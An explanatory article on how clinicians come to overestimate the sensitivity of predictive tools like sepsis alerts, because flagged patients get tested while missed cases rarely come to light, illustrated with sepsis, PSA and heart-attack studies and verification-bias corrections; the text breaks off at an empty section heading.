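# How one-sided outcome feedback makes clinicians overtrust predictive tools

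## Background: the four results of a prediction and what clinicians learn of each

A clinical predictive tool is software that scores a patient's risk of a condition and may raise an alert when the score passes a set level. Hospitals use such tools to look for general deterioration and for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model from the records-software company Epic Systems, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's own count of 731 hospitals using the model's second version in August 2025.

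Doctors and nurses who use a tool like this judge its accuracy partly from outcome feedback, meaning what they later learn about whether a patient had the predicted condition. They usually find out what was wrong with the patients the tool flagged, because those patients get tests, but they learn much less often which unflagged patients had the condition. They may therefore conclude that the tool misses fewer cases than it does.

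### Four patients on one ward

Imagine a surgical ward that uses a sepsis alert.

A 71-year-old woman had a bowel operation two days ago. During the night, her score passes the alert level, and the nurse calls the duty doctor, who takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics. By the next afternoon, the laboratory has found bacteria in her blood and her kidneys are working poorly. She had sepsis, so the alert was a correct flag (a true positive).

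A 58-year-old man with a fever and a fast pulse sets off the same alert, but this time it is a false alarm (a false positive). He gets the same tests and antibiotics. His cultures stay clear, the fever settles, and the doctor stops the antibiotics after two days.

A 45-year-old woman is recovering from surgery on a broken ankle. Her sepsis score stays low, nobody looks for sepsis, and she goes home without developing it. Her case is a correct non-flag (a true negative).

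An example of a missed case (a false negative) is a man of 80 with a broken hip who also has a low score. The team blames his drowsiness on painkillers, but a urinary tract infection has begun to damage his kidneys. The next evening his blood pressure drops and he moves to intensive care, where a different team diagnoses sepsis.

The ward staff learn quite different amounts about these people. For the first two, the alert led to tests, and the staff who had seen the alert got the results within days, so they could hardly avoid comparing the results with the alert. They learn only that nothing much happened to the woman with the ankle. They may well hear that the man of 80 had sepsis, but to learn that the tool had missed it, somebody would have to look up his earlier scores and notice that no alert had appeared. Missed cases can also go unnoticed in other ways.

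Verification means establishing whether a patient had the condition, through a test, a review or later follow-up. On this ward, whether a patient receives verification depends largely on whether the alert fired.

### The same results in 1,000 patients

Counting patients of each kind requires a reference standard, the best available method of deciding whether the condition was present. No perfect standard exists for sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Their count therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, as they acknowledge. If the man of 80 had died without cultures or antibiotics, they would have counted him as a patient without sepsis.

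For the arithmetic it helps to set that problem aside. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through a hospital, that 100 of them have the disease, and that a perfect reference standard identifies all 100. The tool produces these results:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 correct flags | 90 false alarms | 150 |
| Unflagged | 40 missed cases | 810 correct non-flags | 850 |
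| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Both figures depend on whether patients have the disease, which clinicians at the bedside don't yet know.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 810 of 850, or 95.3%.

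This tool misses 40 of every 100 cases, although its negative predictive value of 95.3% makes it sound as if it seldom misses any. The figure is high mainly because the disease is uncommon. Without the tool, a clinician who assumed that every patient was free of the disease would be right 90% of the time. The absence of an alert raises that to 95.3%, a useful but modest improvement.

The same gap is starker in real sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, about 3% of them with sepsis. They set sensitivity at 60% by choosing a score cutoff for each site. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%, positive predictive value from 13% to 26%, and negative predictive value from 97% to 99%. At the University of Michigan, 1,345 encounters met the sepsis criteria. A sensitivity of 60% leaves about 540 of them unflagged, even though the negative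 predictive value was 98%.

Wong and colleagues' Michigan count also excludes patients who met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the developer considers scores at that stage unreliable. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis encounters. A nurse on the ward would still be caring for them without a dependable alert.

Sensitivity can be lower than 60% in practice. *External validation* tests a tool on patients other than those used to build it. In an external validation across 38,455 hospitalisations, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

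All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the tool raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases and produces more false alarms. The right threshold also differs between hospitals. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, a patient with a score of 30 would be flagged at Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moves between the two cannot safely rely on an opinion formed at the first hospital about what the tool misses.

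### Overtrust, reliance and automation bias

Overtrust means believing a tool is more accurate than it is. Reliance means letting its output change what one decides or does. A clinician can do either without the other.

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to work on autopilots and factory control systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. The paper defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do.

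A nurse who believes that the alert catches nearly every case might still examine every patient because hospital rules require it, which is overtrust without reliance. A doctor with thirty patients might rely on the tool without overtrusting it, seeing the flagged patients first for lack of time despite thinking poorly of the tool. An observer who only watched them work would misjudge how much each of them trusts it.

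Some research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) uses it only for not acting when no alarm sounds, and calls acting on an alarm "compliance". The broader meaning covers both behaviours, but reliance in the narrower sense matters most for missed cases.

Few healthcare studies measure overtrust directly. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found 57 that measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, such as survey scales, and 17 used observed behaviour. Only 6 used a calibration measure, which compares trust or reliance with whether the tool was right. Even if a survey finds that doctors trust a tool a great deal, researchers need to know the tool's actual accuracy to tell whether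 that trust is excessive.

People often confuse a third idea, automation bias, with the other two. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a fuller definition, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces omission errors, in which the user overlooks a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which the user follows an alert that is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists automation complacency separately, as poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a highly reliable one.

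Lyell and colleagues tested for both errors with 120 Australian medical students, who prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one real prescribing error. The students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with working alerts. When the software failed to warn them, they missed it in 78%, although the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them a drug reference to check. In the same case, the software also raised a false alert about a safe drug, and the students left that drug out 64% of the time. The false alert may have drawn their attention away from the real error, so the missing warning may not account for the whole rise from 49% to 78%.

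Qualified specialists are also susceptible to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy among the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal.

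None of this is yet evidence about one-sided feedback. The students in the prescribing experiment had watched a video of the alerts working and heard that the alerts were highly accurate, which was apparently enough to produce automation bias. That bias can arise from a tool's reputation, a heavy workload or convenience, so finding it on a ward would not show what caused it.

### The claim, and the complication of false alarms

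The central claim is that one-sided follow-up is one source of overtrust. In the example of 1,000 patients, clinicians learn what happened to the 150 patients the tool flagged, including the 60 cases it caught, but they learn of only a few of the 40 cases it missed. Their trust in the tool therefore gradually rises as they gain experience.

This claim still needs to be tested, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Follow-up might be less one-sided than it appears, because staff often see a patient with untreated sepsis become very ill. Clinicians might also allow for the missed cases they don't see. If most missed cases stay hidden, apparent sensitivity, which is computed only from known cases, will exceed 60%, but a doctor who knows that unflagged patients get fewer tests need not accept that figure. Some clinicians may never form a view about missed cases.

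The 150 flagged patients include 90 false alarms, which clinicians see just as readily as the correct flags. Three in every five alerts lead to tests that find nothing. Real sepsis alerts are wrong even more often. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospitalisation for the second Epic model at a threshold of 25. When each score was counted separately, the value fell to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

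Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers of alarm systems usually set thresholds low to miss few critical events. The resulting frequent false alarms lower operators' trust and slow their responses, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Visible feedback on flagged patients may therefore lower clinicians' overall opinion of the tool.

The claim therefore makes better sense as a prediction of a specific error than of a general rise in trust. The error is to believe that the tool raises many false alarms but rarely misses a case. A clinician who believes this could be right about the alerts, knowing from experience that about 40% are genuine, but wrong about the unflagged patients. Suppose a doctor has seen all 60 correct flags and believes that the tool catches 90% of cases. She would infer that there were about 67 cases in total, with about 7 among the 850 unflagged patients, or about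 1 in 130. In fact, 40 of the unflagged patients had the condition, or about 1 in 21. For an unflagged patient who looks slightly unwell, that difference could determine whether she orders a blood culture.

People may not keep two such opinions separate. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which people trust a particular function of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. If clinicians hold a single opinion of the tool, the 90 false alarms will also make them less confident that a patient without an alert is safe, and the predicted error may never develop. If they judge alerts and the absence of alerts separately, no number of false alarms will correct what they believe about missed cases. A survey that measures only overall trust in the tool would not distinguish these possibilities, since a doctor who is tired of false alarms could give a low rating and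 still take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

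## How missed cases drop out of a clinician's sight

A doctor who believes her hospital's sepsis alert rarely misses a case would change her mind if she learned of enough missed cases. But she learns of few, and following two patients with the same illness through the same emergency department shows why.

### One illness, two scores

A retired teacher and a bus driver, both in their sixties, arrive at an emergency department on the same evening with fever and back pain. Each has a kidney infection that has begun to affect other organs. The department's sepsis tool raises an alert at a score of 25, so it flags the teacher, who scores 31, but not the driver, who scores 12.

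The alert prompts the doctor to take blood cultures from the teacher, start antibiotics and admit him. By morning the cultures are growing bacteria. The doctor finds the result in the same record that showed her the alert, and she can count the alert as a success for the tool.

She orders no tests for the driver because there is no alert, flu is going round, and he looks well enough. There will therefore be no result to contradict the low score.

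A patient whose sepsis is missed may go home, as most emergency patients do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. In 68% of them, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted to the same hospital. Only 374 of those 135,163 visits met the Sepsis-3 criteria, compared with 4,328 of the 43,247 in which the patient went from the emergency department to a hospital bed. Much of that difference must arise because doctors admit the sicker patients. But those criteria also count a patient who leaves without cultures or antibiotics as free of sepsis, even if the sepsis was missed.

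Two days later the driver becomes confused, and an ambulance takes him to a hospital nearer his home, where doctors diagnose sepsis. The delay makes it hard to say whether the tool missed anything, because the sepsis might have developed after he left. Researchers set a time window for counting misses, and their choice greatly changes the result. Wong and colleagues set cutoffs that caught 60% of sepsis cases over the whole hospital stay, but only 25% to 44% of the individual scores calculated in the last four hours before onset were above those cutoffs. The first doctor has no fixed window and can reasonably suppose that the infection got worse later.

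She may never have to consider the question. The staff at the second hospital are busy treating the driver, they may not know who saw him first, and nobody has the job of writing to her. If she does hear about the case, perhaps through a complaint, she will hear that she sent home a man with sepsis.

Someone would have to look up the driver's old score to discover that the tool had missed him too. The tools produce many scores; the typical patient at the University of Michigan had 93 in Wong and colleagues' data. The driver's score of 12 is in a log somewhere, but a colleague reviewing his notes would find a fever, a discharge letter and no cultures. Because the low score, unlike an alert, left no entry in the notes, the reviewer would record a human omission without mentioning the tool.

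Even a doctor who did think about the tool could misread a missing alert, since a low score is only one possible cause. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, describe a system that displayed alerts only in departments where the hospital had switched it on. Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for some hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, using data from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Muting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The drop probably occurred because patients who develop sepsis often set off early alerts that look false, and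 the mute then suppresses the later alerts that would have mattered. A nurse would then see no alert in the critical hours, even though the score was high.

### Forms that open only when an alert closes

Some hospitals ask clinicians directly whether the tool was right, but they usually put the question on the alert itself, so clinicians aren't asked about the cases the tool failed to flag.

Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked for the software company Dedalus Healthcare, installed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury in three German hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Users could give feedback at the moment they closed an alert. At the Marienhospital in Stuttgart, the kidney-injury alerts drew 134 entries:

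| User's verdict on closing the alert | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already aware of the risk | 51 | 38% |
| Prediction useful | 46 | 34% |
| False positive | 37 | 28% |

These entries give some indication of how users regard the alerts. However many the hospital collects, they cannot reveal missed cases, because an unflagged patient has no alert to close. Of the hospital's 8,861 patients, 838 (about 9.5%) had kidney injury, and the form does not show how many of those the tool failed to flag. A manager who read only the feedback might see that users rejected just over a quarter of the alerts and conclude that the tool was doing well, even though the feedback covers only the patients it flagged.

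The entries are not fully reliable even as a record of the alerts. Of the 37 patients whose alerts users called false, 20 had left hospital and received their final diagnosis codes by the time of the analysis. Four of the 20 had a code for kidney injury, though with so few patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. The users were not necessarily wrong at the time, since the tool predicts a risk and some of these patients may have developed the injury afterwards. But the users made their entries before the outcome was known, and a doctor who never went back to those four patients would remember four false alarms. She would then trust the alerts too little, while her view of the unflagged patients would not change.

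The hospital did have the information that the form left out. Sun and colleagues stored every prediction, including the low ones, and measured the models' accuracy by comparing the predictions with the diagnosis codes at discharge. Doctors usually define kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but a patient whose creatinine rose without anybody noticing may never get the code. The comparison can therefore reveal cases that the tool missed and the staff found, but it will tend to leave out cases that both missed.

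### Biopsies of men with normal PSA

The surest way to find missed cases is to test people with no clinical reason to be tested. Doctors rarely do this because the expense and risk of harm are hard to justify, but researchers did it in a large prostate cancer trial.

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein measured with a blood test. Doctors use the result much as they use a risk score, though it requires no software. For years, a level above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre was the usual reason for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes small samples of the prostate for examination under a microscope.

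*Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice* (Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues, 2002) covers 41,261 men who had a PSA test in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1995 and 1997. Only 2,620 of them (6.3%) had a biopsy within a year, and 930 of those had cancer. Among the men who had a biopsy, a PSA cutoff of 4 ng/mL appeared to catch 86% of cancers.

That figure came from a very uneven sample. Men with a PSA of 4 or more were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men with a lower PSA. Together with the published counts, this implies that roughly 30% of the men above the cutoff had a biopsy, compared with about 2% of the men below it. Hoffman and colleagues pointed out this problem and noted that almost all published studies of PSA shared it. Of the 691 men who had a biopsy despite a PSA of 4 or less, about 19% had cancer. Nobody knew how many of the tens of thousands of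 low-PSA men without a biopsy had cancer.

Between 1993 and 2003, the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial followed 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or over at 221 American centres, half of them on placebo. All had a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal physical examination of the prostate when they joined. They had both checks again each year, and doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA passed 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. After seven years, doctors recommended a biopsy to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer, whatever his results, which made it possible to find cancers the checks had missed.

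In the placebo group, 2,950 men had that final biopsy without ever having had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. The biopsy found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%). Under the usual rules, none of these men would have had a biopsy, and their doctors would have kept counting their test results as correct negatives. The share with cancer rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% of men at 0.5 or below to 26.9% of men between 3.1 and 4.0. Doctors use the cutoff to decide whether to look for cancer, but nothing in the biology changes at that level.

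In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used the same trial to estimate the sensitivity of PSA testing. Of 8,575 men in the placebo group, 65% had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 had cancer. A PSA cutoff of 4.1 missed about four in five of the cancers, with a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%.

Missing biopsies do not account for the whole gap between 86% and 20.5%, because the two groups of men also differed. The trial admitted only men who started with a PSA of 3.0 or less, so it left out the men with high readings whose cancers the test detects most easily. The Albuquerque group included 206 men with a PSA above 20. Even in the trial, about a third of the men never had a biopsy. The gap is in the direction that one-sided testing would produce, but it does not measure how much of the difference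 came from that testing.

The missed cancers may not all have mattered. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports a caution that a cancer rate of 15% was to be expected from autopsy studies, and that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant. Of the 449 cancers, 67 were more worrying, with a score of 7 or more on the Gleason scale, which grades how abnormal a tumour looks. Ankerst and colleagues found that PSA separated high-grade cancers from the rest better than it separated cancer from no cancer.

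The test performs even better when judged by deaths. MDedge's *Biopsy Is Discouraged in Men With PSA Less Than 3 ng/mL* describes a Dutch study that tracked 19,970 men for 12 years. Those who started with a PSA below 3 had a 20-fold lower risk of dying of prostate cancer than those who started higher. A urologist could therefore reasonably take a low PSA to mean that a man was unlikely to die of prostate cancer. But if he took it to mean that the man did not have the disease, he was wrong far more often than he could have learned from his own patients. Anyone counting the cases a tool misses therefore has to decide first which condition it is supposed to detect.

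### Heart attacks in patients nobody tested

Most hospitals cannot give every patient an invasive test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) instead identified missed cases from what happened to untested patients afterwards. They studied emergency doctors' decisions about whether to test for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. The doctors in their data had no predictive tool, but the study is relevant here because of how the researchers found the cases those doctors missed.

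Researchers built a model from 246,265 emergency visits between 2012 and 2015. Obermeyer's slides on the work, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, explain that the model used 16,381 pieces of information from the two years before each visit to predict whether a test would find a blockage. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the sample and reported results from the rest. Among tested patients, 14.3% of tests found a blockage, ranging from 1.6% in the group the model ranked lowest to 52.0% in the group it ranked highest. Yet doctors had left 45% of the highest-ranked group untested.

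The doctors may have been right about those patients, because they could see how a patient looked and what the heart tracing showed, which was information the model lacked. Between 98% and 99% of all visits involved no test for a blockage, so for nearly all patients there was no result to show whether the doctor was right.

Obermeyer and Mullainathan looked for adverse events in the records of untested patients whom the model ranked as high-risk. They counted a heart attack confirmed by laboratory results, a cardiac arrest or a death in the 30 days after the visit. They excluded frail patients and anyone whose heart problem the emergency doctors had diagnosed. A doctor might still have suspected a heart attack and decided that testing would not help, so the researchers looked separately at patients who had not had even the cheap first checks. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.9% of those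 with no electrocardiogram (the standard heart tracing) had an adverse event, as did 6.6% of those with no troponin test (a blood test for heart damage). The slides give 2% as the clinical threshold. Doctors order these checks very freely, so their absence suggests that nobody had considered a heart problem.

Later events are an imperfect substitute for a test. Some of these patients may have had a healthy heart on the day and a heart attack two weeks later, which would make the count of missed cases too high. Others may have had a small heart attack, recovered and never returned, which would make the count too low.

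A second comparison avoids some of these doubts. Emergency departments test more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely luck. Overall, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts had no fewer heart attacks or deaths than those who arrived on low-testing shifts. But among the 1% to 2% of patients at highest predicted risk, those who arrived on high-testing shifts were 32% less likely to die over the next year.

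Doctors on those shifts could hardly have noticed the harm, because it fell on a small group of patients and emerged over months. Most of their patients did equally well with or without a test, so extra testing would seem to achieve nothing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Patients without chest pain would then be less likely to get the test that might have revealed the mistake.

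These records show that cases were missed, but not how many of them the first doctor ever learned about. A database can link a visit in March to a death in April without anyone telling the doctor who was on duty in March. The heart-attack, prostate and sepsis studies establish that the losses described for the bus driver can happen on a large scale. They did not measure how often doctors heard about missed cases, and without that number nobody can say how lopsided a typical doctor's experience is.

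### Sepsis tools when somebody checks every score

For sepsis, researchers have checked the scores of all patients, flagged or not. The best-known example, now partly out of date, is the 2021 validation of Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan. The researchers applied the same sepsis criteria to every hospitalisation and compared the results with the model's scores. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

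Those figures surprised many people because Epic, the tool's developer, had reported better ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the research team and Epic had defined sepsis differently. The team did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but considered its definition, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital relying on billing codes would have had a different list of missed cases, and probably a shorter one if staff had failed to code some of the patients.

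Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the second version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Vaidya, a health technology journalist, quotes an Epic spokesperson who cited that validation in reply to a critical review. Most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models. However, a hospital cannot learn from the validation what share of cases the tool misses, because the researchers set the sensitivity at 60%. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

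In two evaluations, the second version calculated scores without showing them to staff. At Tufts, with the cutoff of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the tool caught 62% of 1,049 sepsis cases and missed 399. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues reported results for a much lower cutoff of 9. At that cutoff, the tool caught 82.4% of 5,832 cases and missed about 1,000, but it also flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis. Mass General Brigham, unlike Tufts, had trained the model on its own patients, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference.

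Running a tool silently helps in counting missed cases because staff never see the score, so it cannot influence whom they test. But doctors' own suspicions still can, so a patient whose sepsis neither the tool nor the doctor noticed remains uncounted.

Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the number of sepsis cases depends on the definition. Their 198,494 visits included 5,832 with sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, 3,881 by the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance and 2,366 by a version of the one used for hospital quality reports. Whether an unflagged patient counts as a missed case can therefore depend on the definition, and a doctor who looked up an old score would still have to choose one before she could judge whether the tool had missed a case.

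### Where missed cases are harder to overlook

Sepsis often develops too fast for all of this to happen. At Tufts, 72% of cases arose within 12 hours of arrival. At Emory Healthcare, Wong and colleagues put the median time from arrival to onset at 3.7 hours, and 72% of cases began in the emergency department. A doctor who sees no alert at eight in the evening may well be treating the same patient for sepsis by midnight. If she remembers that there was no alert, she learns of the missed case without needing a letter from another hospital.

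This seriously limits the claim that missed cases stay hidden, though more for some patients than for others. At Michigan, only 39% of cases began in the emergency department. In Dutta and colleagues' data, patients admitted directly to hospital reached the Sepsis-3 criteria after a median of 35 hours, or several shifts. The timing figures also leave out people like the bus driver, who fell ill after leaving. Even when a diagnosis comes quickly, staff have to recall or check what the tool showed earlier, which they are more likely to do an hour later than a day later.

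Routine testing can remove the imbalance. In one of the German hospitals, a bedside assessment for confusion confirmed delirium in a heart-surgery patient the day after his operation, independently of the prediction model. If a unit assesses every patient this way after surgery, it will find delirium as readily in unflagged patients as in flagged ones. Measuring every patient's creatinine each morning does much the same for kidney injury. Staff on such wards could still misjudge their tool, but they would see the cases it missed.

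## How incomplete follow-up inflates apparent sensitivity, and when statistics can correct it

Few hospitals check every patient for every condition their tools predict. Staff on most wards therefore see only some of a tool's results, and successes are overrepresented among them.

### How 60% comes to look like 94%

The tool in the example of 1,000 patients flags 60 of the 100 people who have the disease and misses 40. Suppose staff learn about all 60 flagged cases but only one in ten of the missed ones. They then know of 64 cases, 60 of which the tool flagged. Its apparent sensitivity is 60/64, or 93.8%, although its true sensitivity is 60%.

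The same calculation works for any tool. Let Se be the true sensitivity, v1 the chance that a flagged case comes to light, and v0 the chance that a missed case does. Flagged cases that staff know about make up Se × v1 of all cases, and missed cases that they know about make up (1 − Se) × v0. Apparent sensitivity is the flagged share of the known cases:

apparent sensitivity = (Se × v1) / (Se × v1 + (1 − Se) × v0)

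Only the ratio of v1 to v0 matters. If staff learned of half the flagged cases and 5% of the missed ones, apparent sensitivity would again be 93.8%. A hospital that follows up all its patients more thoroughly will still overestimate sensitivity by the same amount unless it also lowers that ratio.

With v1 fixed at 100%, the example gives these results:

| Missed cases that come to light | Known cases | Apparent sensitivity |
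|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60% |
| 50% | 80 | 75% |
| 25% | 70 | 86% |
| 10% | 64 | 94% |
| 5% | 62 | 97% |
| None | 60 | 100% |

Hidden cases also make good and bad tools look more alike. If only one in ten missed cases is later discovered, a tool that catches 30% of cases appears to catch 81%, and a tool that catches 90% appears to catch 99%. A hospital comparing the two tools on its known cases would see a gap of 18 percentage points, when the real gap is 60.

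The one-in-ten figure is invented, but real testing can be about as uneven. In Albuquerque, men with a high PSA were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men with a low one. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses the records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors then performed angiography, the invasive reference standard, on 30% of the patients with an abnormal scan and 3.5% of those with a normal one.

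### What to assume about patients nobody checked

Estimates of negative predictive value and specificity are also wrong, and the error depends on how one counts the unverified patients. A doctor who knows of only 4 cases among the 850 unflagged patients may count the other 846 as correctly unflagged and calculate a negative predictive value of 99.5%, when the true figure is 95.3%.

Researchers often leave unverified patients out of the analysis, which causes a different error. Suppose the hospital verified all 150 flagged patients and a random 85 of the unflagged ones, of whom 4 had the disease and 81 did not. Of these 235 patients, 171 did not have the disease, and the tool left 81 of those 171 unflagged. Specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%, instead of 90%.

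| | True value | Unverified patients counted as healthy | Unverified patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90.4% | 47.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.3% | 99.5% | 95.3% |

Statisticians call this error verification bias, which arises when a tool's result influences which patients get verified. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain why the predictive values in the last column are still correct. If the tool's result alone determines who gets verified, the verified patients within each group are typical of that group. Sensitivity and specificity combine the flagged and unflagged groups, so they are distorted when one group is over-represented among verified patients.

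Tests are often missing for a good reason. When doctors scan a patient with oesophageal cancer for distant tumours, for example, they can biopsy only the spots that the scan shows, so if the scan is clear, they have nothing to biopsy.

A doctor's experience probably resembles the column in which unverified patients count as healthy, since an unflagged patient who goes home and never returns looks like someone the tool was right not to flag. People who build predictive models can make the same assumption in their data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that a negative label may mean only that the patient was never tested.

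### Why more experience does not help

Adding patients reduces the error from chance but not the error from hidden cases, because nine in ten of each new year's missed cases stay hidden too.

An idealised doctor starts by treating every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely. She updates this belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and assumes that the cases she hears about are a fair sample of all cases. After she hears about f flagged cases and m missed ones, her average estimate of the sensitivity is (f + 1) / (f + m + 2).

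| Known cases | Flagged | Missed | Her estimate of sensitivity | Range she considers 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 89% | 71% to 99% |
| 64 | 60 | 4 | 92% | 85% to 97% |
| 640 | 600 | 40 | 94% | 92% to 95% |

The true value of 60% lies outside her range from the start, and she becomes steadily more confident in the wrong answer. She updates correctly, but she wrongly assumes that known cases are typical.

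Nothing in the known cases would reveal that error to her. Several quite different tools would each have given her 60 flagged cases and 4 missed ones:

| True sensitivity | Missed cases that come to light | All cases among 1,000 patients | Cases she never hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 100% | 64 | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 60% | 10% | 100 | 36 |
| 30% | 3% | 200 | 136 |

In statistics, a quantity is not identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Sensitivity is not identifiable from known cases alone, because a tool that misses many cases, few of which are ever discovered, can produce the same data as a tool that misses few cases, all of which are discovered.

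A more careful doctor would admit that she doesn't know v0. If she thinks it could be anywhere between 5% and 50%, the same 64 cases are consistent with a sensitivity between about 43% and 88%. She could watch the tool for thirty years without narrowing that range much. She needs another kind of information, such as the total number of cases in the hospital or test results from patients the tool did not flag.

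### Scaling up from the patients somebody checked

If a hospital has verified even some of its unflagged patients, it can try to work out how many cases there are among the rest. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the classic method in 1983. It takes the share of verified patients who had the disease in each group and applies that share to the whole group:

estimated cases in a group = patients in the group × (cases found ÷ patients verified)

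In the example, staff verified all 150 flagged patients and found 60 cases, so that count needs no adjustment. They verified 85 of the 850 unflagged patients, or one in ten, and found 4 cases. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 40 cases, which returns sensitivity to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. The other 81 unflagged patients they verified did not have the disease. Scaling that number up to 810 in the same way restores specificity to 90%.

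Correcting for incomplete follow-up can reverse a test's apparent strengths and weaknesses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity 58%. After correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity 91%, so the scan misses many more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than the uncorrected figures implied.

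In Arifin and Yusof's heart-scan data, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raised specificity from 14% to 59%. A rough correction for the Albuquerque men, based on biopsy rates of 30% above the PSA cutoff and 2% below it, lowers the test's sensitivity from 86% to about 29%. That is much closer to the 20.5% from the prostate trial. But the estimate depends on the few low-PSA men who had biopsies being typical of all low-PSA men, and doctors probably had some reason for choosing them.

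### When one patient changes the answer

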